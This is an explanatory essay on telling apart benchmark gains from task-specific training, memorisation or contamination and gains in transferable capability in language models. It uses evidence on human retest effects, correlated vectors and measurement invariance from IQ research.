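# When benchmark gains reflect task-specific training rather than transferable capability

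## What a higher benchmark score can mean

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, consisting of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, publish benchmark scores with almost every release, and researchers, customers and governments use those scores to judge how fast the technology is advancing. A score can rise because a model has become more capable in general, or because its developer trained it on tasks much like the ones in the test. Psychologists have long faced the same ambiguity when people retake or practise for ability tests, and researchers now use some of the methods psychologists developed for it to study AI.

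*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular grade-school mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer short word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. People can observe only the percentage of matches, and they infer the reasoning ability from it.

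Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adjust the model using selected examples, feedback on its answers, and practice on tasks that a program can grade. Task-specific training is training on material that was chosen for a benchmark's tasks or closely resembles them. It can happen at either stage, by accident or on purpose.

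### Four explanations and four further tests

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a physics benchmark correctly, and its successor answers 80%. The successor may have memorised answers. If the questions were in its training data, it can reproduce the solutions without working them out.

The successor may instead have become better at the task format. In that case, it has learned which formulas such questions usually call for, how they are phrased, and what a plausible wrong option looks like. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes how example problems expose a model to the statistical regularities of a particular test, which can raise its score without improving its general reasoning. The successor may also have become better at physics in whatever form the problems come. Or it may have gained a broader ability, such as keeping a long chain of reasoning free of errors, which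 helps with physics and much else.

A trained-in skill is an ability to do one kind of task that comes from training on that kind of task and does not carry over to others. Format skill is the clearest example. The broader ability is a transferable capability, meaning that it also shows on tasks the model was not trained for. Domain skill falls somewhere between the two, depending on how broadly one defines "one kind of task".

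All four explanations fit the rise from 60 to 80 equally well, but they predict different scores on other tests. The numbers below are invented and assume that the old model scored 60 on every test in the table.

| What produced the gain | Original questions | Same questions, reworded | New questions of the same type | Different physics test | Unrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | 80 | 67 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
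| Skill at the task format | 80 | 79 | 78 | 62 | 60 |
| Skill in physics | 80 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 61 |
| Broader ability | 80 | 80 | 79 | 76 | 73 |

Memorised answers still help somewhat when a benchmark question is reworded, because the model may recognise it, but they don't help with newly written questions. Skill with a question format carries over to new questions in that format and helps less when the format changes. If the benchmark covers physics, only a test unrelated to physics can distinguish skill in physics from a broader ability.

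A higher score usually reflects a mixture of task-specific and broader improvement. Suppose a model scores 60 on a physics benchmark and its successor scores 80. The successor also scores 71 on new questions of the same type, 65 on a different physics test and 62 on an unrelated test. If the tests are equally hard, which they seldom are, then roughly 9 of the 20 points gained are specific to the original questions, 6 to their format and 3 to physics, and the other 2 reflect something broader. This estimate also depends on what else the developer trained for. A company that trains its model separately for twenty benchmarks can raise all twenty scores, so a gain on an "unrelated" test among those twenty isn't evidence of broader ability.

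The rewording test is the easiest to run. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) applied it to 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning 57 subjects. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. That looks like a mild form of the memorisation pattern, but individual models varied. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the paraphrases, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the originals, barely above guessing among four options, which suggests trouble with the answer format more than a lack of knowledge. With 100 questions, a single score near 60% has a standard error of about five points. The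 experiment is fair evidence that some models from 2024 and 2025 relied on familiar wording, but it is too imprecise to show reliably how much.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar list several routes: web crawls that pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, question-and-answer sets for post-training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better score. Developers acting in good faith can still get inflated scores. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams work for years to improve on one popular benchmark, they keep the methods that suit it, and this selection has much the same effect as contamination even if no model was trained on the questions.

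SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in open-source projects, is a well-documented case. A model receives the report and the code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for certain tasks. Google's model did so when given little more than a task's identification number. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the instructions, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped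 reporting the score.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, because passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Others required details missing from the instructions, which a model could supply only from memory or by a lucky guess. The size of the rise is therefore little guide to how much of it came from skill.

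### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call improvement on an untrained task near transfer if the task closely resembles the trained one, and far transfer if the two have little in common. In the table, new questions of the same type measure the nearest transfer and the unrelated test measures the farthest. The different physics test could count as either near or far. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of brain-training research, says that no official method is known for sorting tests into the two categories.

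Near transfer is also ambiguous. As *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* explains, people may improve on a similar task because the underlying skill improved, or because a strategy they learned in training also works there. So even if a benchmark's creators write new questions and rule out memorised answers, they may still not know whether a model has become better at physics or only at their style of physics question.

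In people, training one skill rarely improves unrelated skills, an effect called far transfer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training, and found small to moderate benefits for other mental skills and schoolwork. The benefits were smaller in better-designed experiments, such as those that also gave the comparison group an activity. A later synthesis, *Cognitive Training*, found no far transfer in any of the training domains it covered. When a person's score rises after practice, the sensible first guess is therefore that the improvement is specific to what they practised. These results are a weaker guide to language models, whose training covers far more material than a course of chess lessons.

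### What a score licenses one to infer

Task-specific training is fine in itself. A company that wants a model to fix software bugs should train it on fixing bugs, and its customers benefit when it does. Some researchers propose giving every model the same practice on a task before testing it. The problem arises when someone treats the resulting score as evidence of a wider ability.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure. The idea goes back to a 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes as concerning attributes that no one can measure directly. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in their review offered evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks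 largely useless, which seems too strong because validity depends on the claim being made. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but find the inference from that to "logical reasoning" weak.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind each inference from a benchmark score. The inference that needs the fewest is from a score to the model's expected performance on more questions from the same source. It is justified if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination breaks the first condition, so even this inference can fail. A claim about other tests in the same field, or about the general ability those tests are meant to measure, needs further assumptions, each supported by its own evidence.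 The columns of the table are one way to collect that evidence.

### Latent abilities and the item response curve

A latent ability is one that researchers don't observe directly but estimate from its effects on several tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the standard model, x = Lf + e. For one test and one ability, this means that the score equals the ability multiplied by a factor loading, plus a remainder. The factor loading is how strongly the score depends on the ability. If scores and ability are both in standard-deviation units, a loading of 0.8 means that a test-taker one standard deviation above average in the ability should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test. The remainder includes everything specific to the test, such as its format, as well as luck. Task-specific training can raise the score by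 raising the remainder, without changing the ability.

A single test cannot show which of the two changed. Kearns explains that researchers with several tests check whether tests of the same ability correlate with one another, and whether they correlate less with tests of other abilities. If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with scores on history trivia as with scores on other mathematics benchmarks, there is little reason to treat mathematical ability as separate.

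In people, nearly all mental tests correlate positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 for children's performance in school subjects, and proposed a general factor, g, to account for the correlations. In his data, classics had a loading on g, or correlation with it, of about 0.96, and music about 0.65. If a gain in scores came from g, tests with high loadings should rise more than those with low loadings. But g is a summary of correlations, and Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any single ability behind them.

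Item response theory (IRT) works at the level of the single question. Its item response curve gives the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The parameter *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and *c* is the chance of guessing right.

Because of the curve's shape, gains in percentage points are hard to compare across tests. For four-option questions with c at 0.25 and a at 1, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 lifts the expected score from 62.5% to about 80% on questions of difficulty 0, but only from about 29% to 34% on questions of difficulty 3. A broad gain in ability can therefore look narrow if the unrelated test is much too hard or very easy.

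### Capability thresholds

These inferences matter most in frontier safety policies, which set out how developers of the most advanced models will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or limits on its release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with recommendations for the whole industry. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They describe what a model could do in the world. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is meaningful help to a novice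 in creating a known biological threat. Before release, a company has mostly test results, and inferring real-world ability from them is a claim about construct validity. If the company mistakes skill with the test format for real research ability, it may hold back a model that needs no extra safeguards. If it attributes a real advance to practice on the test, it could release a dangerous model without those safeguards.

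## People who take the same IQ test twice

People who take an intelligence test a second time usually do better, even when nobody has taught them anything in between. A retest gain is the rise in score when people retake the same test or an equally hard version of it. Clinics that test patients before and after treatment have to allow for this gain, as do employers who let rejected applicants try again. Retest gains are a simpler case than a new AI model's higher benchmark score, because the test-takers are the same people and researchers know how often they have taken the test. Even so, psychologists have long disagreed about whether the gain has anything to do with intelligence.

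### How much people gain

*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 122 studies, with 153,185 participants, in which people took a test up to four times. Scores rose until the third session and then stopped rising. The size of the gain depended on the ability tested, the test's content, the participants' ages, the time between sessions, and whether the later test reused questions.

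People typically gain between 0.23 and 0.42 standard deviations from the first test to the second. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) draws this range from four meta-analyses, including the one above. IQ scales usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the gain is roughly three and a half to six points. A person who first scored exactly average would move ahead of another 9% to 16% of the population.

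The plateau after the third session is less certain. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) pooled 68 studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations on the first retest and kept rising until the fourth session. On tests of mental speed, Scharfen, Blum and Holling found that response times kept falling across all four sessions they covered. Estimates of how long gains take to disappear range from about two years to thirteen.

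Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) found much larger gains in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*. They tested 203 people three times, and scores rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest, with the largest gains in memory and the smallest in creativity. Participants did not differ significantly in how fast they improved. If everyone gains about the same amount, an employer can still rank applicants who have all taken the test equally often. But those applicants' scores would overstate their ability relative to people taking the test for the first time.

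### Three causes, with different consequences for the score

*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* (Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling, 2019) lists three possible causes of higher scores on a retest, using a scheme from Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007). The ability itself may grow, because taking the test exercises it. Things that held people back the first time, such as anxiety, unfamiliar equipment or a misunderstood rule, may interfere less. Or people may learn skills that help only on that test, such as finding the right option by ruling out the wrong ones.

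Suppose an applicant scores 100 and then 106. If the applicant's ability grew, both scores were correct at the time. If the applicant was nervous the first time, 106 is the better estimate, but if the applicant learned a trick, 100 is. An employer who sees only the two numbers can't tell which score to believe.

Real growth in ability has the weakest support as an explanation for higher scores on a retest. Lievens and colleagues thought it unlikely that merely retaking a test could improve a complex ability. Scharfen, Blum and Holling add that if growth were the only cause, the test would still measure the same thing as before, but researchers have often found that a test's validity changes on retesting.

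Several findings suggest that people who retake a test gain skill specific to that test. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling describe a study by Lievens and colleagues in which retest scores depended less on g, the general factor, and more on memory than first scores did. In another study, a factor analysis of working-memory tasks found an additional factor at the second session, which may reflect practice on those particular tasks. In a third, more participants memorized items in groups at the retest than at the first test.

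Anxiety also contributes, at least early on. Anxious people tend to get lower scores, but this may be because anxiety disrupts their thinking or because people who are bad at tests have reason to worry about them. Jendryczko and colleagues separated the two explanations with a model in which each answer depends on both ability and anxiety. In simplified form:

answer = λ × ability − γ × anxiety + remainder

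Here λ is the question's loading on ability and γ is how much anxiety lowers performance. The model also allows ability and anxiety to correlate, so that a link between low ability and anxiety isn't mistaken for an effect of anxiety on performance.

Participants in their experiment took a figural matrices test, which involves completing a pattern of shapes, in seven sessions. Anxiety lowered performance only in the first two sessions, and by substantially less in the second. The largest retest gain also came between those two sessions. After the model adjusted for this effect of anxiety, anxious participants were no less able than calm ones. But scores rose until the fourth session, and there was no sign of anxiety distorting them by the third, so the gain from the third session to the fourth needs another explanation.

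### The method of correlated vectors

The psychologist Arthur Jensen's method of correlated vectors is a simple way to check whether the tests with the highest loadings on g gained the most, as they should if practice raises g. A vector here is a list of numbers, one for each test.

The researcher starts with a battery of several subtests and runs a factor analysis, which estimates each subtest's loading on g from the correlations among them. Next, the researcher works out the average gain on each subtest and divides it by that subtest's standard deviation, so that the gains are on one scale. The last step is to correlate the list of loadings with the list of gains. Here is an invented example with five subtests:

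| Subtest | Loading on g | Retest gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Block patterns | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Picture puzzles | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Symbol copying | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average loading is 0.60 and the average gain is 0.30. Vocabulary is 0.20 above average in loading and 0.20 below average in gain, so the product of the two differences is −0.04. The products for the other four subtests are −0.01, 0, 0 and −0.04, which brings the total to −0.09. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Both sums are 0.10, so the correlation is −0.09 / 0.10 = −0.90.

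If practice had raised only g, each subtest's gain would equal its loading multiplied by the rise in g. A rise of half a standard deviation would produce gains of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and the correlation between gains and loadings would be +1. The correlation of −0.90 in the example is evidence that most of the improvement came from something other than g.

The sample size in this calculation is the number of subtests, no matter how many people took them. With five subtests, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

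### "No g" and "quite a lot of g"

*Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007), by te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, is the best-known use of the method on retest gains. They combined 64 test-retest studies of Dutch, British and American IQ batteries, with 26,990 participants in total. They reported a correlation of −1.00 between g loadings and gains, and concluded that the gains contain no g.

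That perfect correlation is an estimate of what the studies would have shown with perfect measurement, not a correlation observed in raw data. It includes corrections for sampling error, unreliable estimates of the loadings and of the gains, the narrow range of loadings in real batteries, and the imperfect way any battery measures g. All of these except the first push the estimate further from zero. As an invented example, suppose the average observed correlation is −0.70, and the reliability is 0.9 for the loadings and 0.6 for the gains. Dividing by the square root of 0.9 × 0.6 gives −0.95. Dividing again by 0.9, for imperfect measurement of g, gives −1.06, which is impossible for a correlation. Such corrections can therefore turn a strong correlation into a perfect one. Wicherts (2017), in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, noted that nobody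 had formally studied the technical details of combining this method with such meta-analytic corrections.

The 2007 paper also reanalysed a training study from South Africa. Participants took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made up entirely of pattern puzzles, before and after training with a teacher's guidance. Because there was only one test, the researchers treated each puzzle as a subtest. The correlation between a puzzle's loading and its gain was −0.39, the loadings fell after training, and participants with low initial scores gained more than those with high ones.

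Six years earlier, te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve (2001), in *Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests: Quite a Lot of g*, compared plain retesting with coaching, in which someone actively teaches the test-taker. Their coaching data, but not their practice data, supported the hypothesis that tests with higher g loadings are less open to preparation. A synthesis of 64 studies is better evidence than a single paper for the average direction of the correlation. But both papers found signs that a set of tests depends less on g after some kind of training, and Lievens and colleagues found the same for retesting.

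### What the correlation can hide

A more serious problem than the method's corrections is that the correlation can be zero even when g is strongly involved, if other sources of variation are involved too, as Ashton and Lee (2005) showed in *Problems with the method of correlated vectors*. The correlation can even be perfectly negative when g rises by a large amount, as a small change to the example above shows. If g rises by half a standard deviation, it adds 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to the five subtests. If test-specific skill adds nothing to vocabulary and 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 to the others, the total gains are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and their correlation with the loadings is exactly −1.00.

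That pattern of skill is plausible. A vocabulary test loads heavily on g, but people learn few new words by taking it, whereas they can learn a lot about how to solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The correlation may partly reflect which kinds of task happen to have high g loadings.

The sizes of the gains are more informative than the correlation. If practice never makes people worse at the specific demands of a test, the part of a gain that comes from g can't exceed the whole gain. In the first example, vocabulary has a loading of 0.80 and gained 0.10, so g can have risen by at most 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. In the second example, the same calculation gives a maximum rise of 0.5 standard deviations. The method of correlated vectors loses this information because adding the same amount to every gain leaves the correlation unchanged.

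Ashton and Lee point out that a subtest's loading is also highly sensitive to which other subtests are in the battery, so a lopsided selection can produce a spurious correlation. For example, a battery with six verbal tests and one spatial test will tend to give the verbal tests high loadings on what all the subtests have in common.

The South African analysis is also weak because it works with single questions. In such studies a question's "loading" is its correlation with the total score, and Wicherts shows that this correlation depends heavily on the test-takers' ability. A question separates people best when about half of them get it right. In his example, five questions work in exactly the same way for three groups of differing ability. One question is so easy for the strongest group that its loading is only 0.04, but in the weakest group it has the highest loading of the five. The loadings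 in those two groups correlate at −0.72.

Wicherts was writing about differences between ethnic groups, but the same arithmetic applies to one group tested twice. People who have just been trained resemble a stronger group, so each question's correlation with the total score would change even if the training had raised only g. The fall in loadings in the South African data is therefore weak evidence that training replaced g with something narrower.

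Wicherts also tried the method on data where it should not have found a difference in g. For one of the two groups, he replaced the 60 Raven's puzzles with 60 questionnaire items about anxiety and anger, or about personality. The method still indicated that the groups differed in g. So when the method is applied to single questions, neither a positive nor a negative result provides much evidence. Results for whole subtests are more reliable, though Wicherts cites work showing that they can also wrongly indicate g or wrongly miss it.

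Most of a retest gain probably isn't a gain in g, because retest scores tend to depend less on g than first scores do, and because new strategies and reduced anxiety can account for much of the rise. But this evidence isn't strong enough to rule out some gain in g.

### Modelling the change directly

Many problems in this area come from working with simple differences between two scores. Such differences are often unreliable. If both tests have the same reliability *r*, meaning the share of the variation in scores that isn't measurement error, and the same spread, and if they correlate with each other at *q*, then:

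reliability of the gain = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the gain score has a reliability of only 0.5. If the correlation falls to 0.5, the reliability of the gain rises to 0.8. Embretson (1992), in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability*, describes this as a paradox, because a low correlation between two versions of a test usually suggests that they are poor measures of the same ability. A five-point gain can also mean different things for weak and strong test-takers. Measurement error also makes low scorers appear to improve most, because someone who was unlucky the first time will usually do better the second time without having learned anything.

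Susan Embretson, a psychologist, had proposed a remedy the year before. In *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change* (1991), she extended a simple form of item response theory to repeated testing. For two sessions, the chances of a correct answer are:

Session 1: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ₁ − b)])

Session 2: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ₁ + θ₂ − b)])

θ₁ is the person's initial ability, *b* is again the question's difficulty, and θ₂ is the change, which Embretson calls modifiability. Each further session adds another term, so performance at the third depends on θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃.

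In the model, three people whose abilities all rise by 0.5 can have different raw gains on a question of difficulty 1. A person with an initial ability of 0 goes from a 27% chance of success to 38%, a gain of 11 percentage points. One who starts at 1 goes from 50% to 62%, a gain of 12 points, and one who starts at 3 goes from 88% to 92%, a gain of 4 points.

To estimate θ₂, a researcher needs to know that the second set of questions wasn't easier than the first. Embretson's 1992 experiment controlled for this by rotating three equivalent forms of a test among three groups, so that every question appeared at every stage. The participants were 582 US Air Force recruits, and she analysed accuracy for 504 of them. They looked at an unfolded shape and chose which of several folded shapes it could make. After a first test, they spent about ten minutes on 15 practice questions with wooden models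 they could fold by hand, then took a second test. They took a third after a short lesson in strategy.

Average scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations after the wooden models and by 0.83 in total after the strategy lesson. Every recruit had the training, so these figures include any gain from simply retaking the test.

Some recruits later took a computer course on electronics, a subject they knew little about. Those who had improved more after using the wooden models learned it more accurately, even after allowing for initial ability. On the easier part of the course, the standardised weights were 0.29 for initial ability, 0.20 for the first change, after the wooden models, and 0.01 for the second change, after the strategy lesson. How much a person improves after a hint seems to reflect their capacity to learn, but this doesn't show that the training itself made anyone better at electronics.

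Recruits also apparently learned a shortcut specific to the test. Embretson had included some questions that people could solve by noticing where a marking was, without mentally folding anything. These were slightly easier than the folding questions at the start, and over the hour the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.48 and then 0.64 on the statistical model's scale of difficulty. Her model for measuring change treats a question's difficulty as the same in every session, so θ₂ includes this kind of gain along with any real growth in spatial ability.

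Latent change models do a similar job with factor analysis. In the version that Jendryczko and colleagues used for their seven sessions, ability at session *k* is the initial ability plus all the changes since:

ηₖ = η₁ + δ₂,₁ + δ₃,₂ + … + δₖ,ₖ₋₁

η₁ is ability at the first session and δ₂,₁ is the change between the first and second. Each term has a weight of exactly 1 and there is no remainder, so the equation simply defines the changes as differences between abilities. The measurement error sits in a separate part of the model that connects ability to the answers, which keeps luck at the first session from passing for a low ability that later improved.

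With several different tests at each session, such a model can do what the method of correlated vectors tries to do. If a single change in g produced the gains, then the average gain on test *j* should be:

gainⱼ = λⱼ × average change in g

The researcher fits this equation to all the tests at once and checks which gains it fails to explain. It fits the five subtests in the table poorly, because the test with half of vocabulary's loading gained five times as much as vocabulary did. The researcher can then add test-specific changes and estimate their sizes, though the estimates depend on which tests are assumed to have gained from g alone. Jendryczko and colleagues had only one type of test, the matrices, as a stand-in for general intelligence, so the changes they measured may include skill with matrices that doesn't help on other tests.

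### From people to language models

Fodor compares training language models on benchmark tasks to practising for an IQ test. When people practise or get coaching on parts of an IQ test, their scores on those parts rise, but the test predicts their performance on other tasks less well. Psychologists therefore recommend limiting how often a person takes the same test. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for language models, because developers can fit a model to a task far more thoroughly, through its architecture, its training data and further training on the task itself. In one experiment Fodor cites, training models on the practice portions of question-answering and reading datasets doubled their performance, but training on some benchmarks also lowered their scores on others.

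He is probably right about the degree. People's retest gains come from an hour or two with a test, often without their learning which answers were right, while a developer can train a model on thousands of similar tasks and correct it on each one. The human gains of 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations, and the plateau after three or four sessions, therefore set no upper limit on how much a model can gain from practice. A long gap between tests also lets people forget what they learned, but a finished model does not change until someone trains it again.

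All three causes of retest gains have counterparts in AI. Training may improve a general ability, improve only the specific skill being trained, or remove an obstacle, for instance by teaching a model to give its answer in the format the scoring program accepts. When it removes an obstacle, the higher score is the more accurate one, as it is for an applicant who is no longer nervous. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation", and some training for a test is elicitation in this sense.

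The human methods require a test before the practice, and a language model seldom has one. Its practice happens during training, before anyone outside the company sees a score, so in Embretson's terms the first published result already reflects θ₁ + θ₂. A total of 1.5 could be an ability of 1.5 with no practice effect, or an ability of 0.5 with a practice effect of 1.0, and no analysis of that one result can distinguish the two. Retesting the finished model doesn't help, because answering questions doesn't change the model unless it keeps notes between sessions. A developer can do better by saving copies of the model during training and testing one from just before the task-specific practice began, although that copy may already have been trained on internet text containing similar tasks.

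The method of correlated vectors can also mislead because AI developers choose what to train for, whereas people in a retest study get about the same practice on every subtest, since they take each one once more. If a developer concentrates on the benchmarks with the highest loadings on a general factor, perhaps because they are the most famous, scores on those benchmarks will rise most. The correlation between loadings and gains will then be positive even if the general factor hasn't changed. Differences in practice can also change rankings. People who improve at about the same rate keep their order, but a company that trains hard for a benchmark can overtake a company that has a more capable model but didn't train hard for it.

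A retest gain is a change in one person between two times, while a new release is usually a different model from the old one, with different training data and often a different size or design. Subtracting the old model's score from the new one's therefore gives a difference between two models, not the change θ₂ in either of them. The closer parallel in psychology is a comparison between people born in different decades, who take the same test after different schooling and with different experience of tests.

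## Rising IQ scores across generations and the test of measurement invariance

IQ scores rose in many countries during the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented much of it. The rise is easy to miss because publishers reset the average to 100 each time they revise a test, but people who take an old version usually score well above 100. In the United States the gain was about three points a decade. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that, by the standards of 1997, the average American of 1932 had an IQ of about 80, and nearly a quarter of Americans then would have seemed intellectually deficient.

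That is hard to believe if taken literally. The gains were also uneven. Scores on pattern puzzles rose a great deal, while scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, which schools teach directly, rose much less. Flynn's example was a question about what a dog and a rabbit have in common. Someone today will probably answer that both are mammals, whereas someone a century ago might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The modern answer scores higher, but it may reflect a habit of sorting things into abstract categories more than greater intelligence.

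So later generations may have become more able, or just better at particular kinds of question. The same two explanations are possible when a new generation of AI models outscores the previous one. Psychologists try to tell them apart by checking whether a test has measurement invariance.

### Equal ability, equal expected scores

A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same expected scores on every part of it, whatever group or generation they belong to. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, give the example of an ethnic minority whose members don't know some of the words in a test's instructions. If their scores come out five IQ points too low as a result, a school shouldn't use the test for important decisions about them. The formal definition is:

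f(x | η, v) = f(x | η)

Here x is the score, η is the latent ability, v is the group, and f is the probability distribution of the scores. The equation means that once a researcher knows someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help to predict their score. The groups can still differ in ability, so a later generation can score higher on an invariant test, but only if it has more of the ability.

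To check this, researchers add an intercept to the factor model:

score = intercept + loading × ability + remainder

x = τ + λη + e

The intercept, τ, is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Researchers usually set zero at one group's average.

Suppose that for people tested in 1970, a puzzle test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 8. Someone whose ability is one standard deviation above average should score 58. If the loading is still 8 for people tested in 2000 but the intercept is 55, they score five points more than equally able people did in 1970, at every level of ability. Psychologists call this uniform bias. If the intercept is still 50 but the loading is 12, the bias depends on ability, and psychologists call it non-uniform. It is zero for someone of average ability, four points for someone one standard deviation above average and eight points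 for someone two above.

### From configural to strict invariance

Researchers check for invariance in steps, adding one requirement at a time.

| Step | What must match between the groups | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which abilities | A puzzle test depends on spatial ability in one generation and on verbal ability in the next |
| Metric | Loadings | A vocabulary test separates able from less able people more sharply in one generation |
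| Scalar | Intercepts | The later generation scores five points more on puzzles at equal ability |
| Strict | Variance of the remainder | Scores scatter more widely around their expected values in one generation |

The researcher fits the factor model to both groups at once, first with only the configural requirement, and then adds the other requirements one at a time. An added requirement can't improve the fit, so the researcher checks whether it makes the fit worse by more than chance would. With four tests of one ability, requiring equal loadings adds three constraints, not four, because the researcher lets the spread of ability differ between the groups. A standard test rejects equal loadings at the 5% level if twice the drop in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is above about 7.8. In large samples even trivial differences are significant, so many researchers also use a fit index. One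 common rule is to reject a requirement if adding it lowers the comparative fit index, which normally lies between 0 and 1, by more than 0.01.

For comparing generations, the scalar step is crucial. If the loadings are equal, the average gain on test *j* is:

gainⱼ = change in τⱼ + λⱼ × change in average ability

If the intercepts haven't changed, each test's gain must be proportional to its loading. The method of correlated vectors rests on a similar idea, and the meta-analysis *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013) used it to estimate a correlation of −0.38 between g loadings and the gains across generations. The scalar step is stricter because it can also detect an equal addition to every test's gain, which would leave that correlation unchanged.

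Wicherts and Dolan also require equal residual variance across groups, because the formal definition of measurement invariance covers the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. Real data seldom meet this requirement.

Many psychologists have tested for invariance without testing the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan describe a survey of 110 invariance studies published in 2005, of which only 27 tested the intercepts. Researchers concluded that their test was invariant in 69 of the studies, but only 16 of those could rule out different intercepts. The omission can reverse a conclusion. In 2004 te Nijenhuis and colleagues reported little bias in the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, when children of immigrants took it. They had compared the loadings and the individual questions across ethnic groups, but not the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the study with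 the intercepts included and found quite severe bias.

### Five intelligence tests across generations

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied the full procedure to the Flynn effect in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* They had original Dutch data on three tests: the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (1967 to 1999), the Differential Aptitude Test (1984 to 1995) and the RAKIT (1982 to 1993). They also reanalysed published results from Estonia and Denmark. They concluded that invariance across generations was untenable. Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that their intercepts had shifted, so people from different generations with the same underlying ability would have had different expected scores on those subtests.

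This is stronger evidence than the uneven gains alone, since some unevenness is normal even when only ability has changed. Wicherts and colleagues found gains that the loadings couldn't explain, and in two of the Dutch datasets the generations were only 11 years apart. Psychologists therefore can't treat the whole rise in IQ as a rise in the abilities these tests are meant to measure.

But ability may still have risen. If enough subtests kept their intercepts, researchers can estimate the change in ability from those subtests and let the other intercepts differ, an approach known as partial invariance. The 2004 study does rule out treating the change in total scores as a direct measure of the change in ability.

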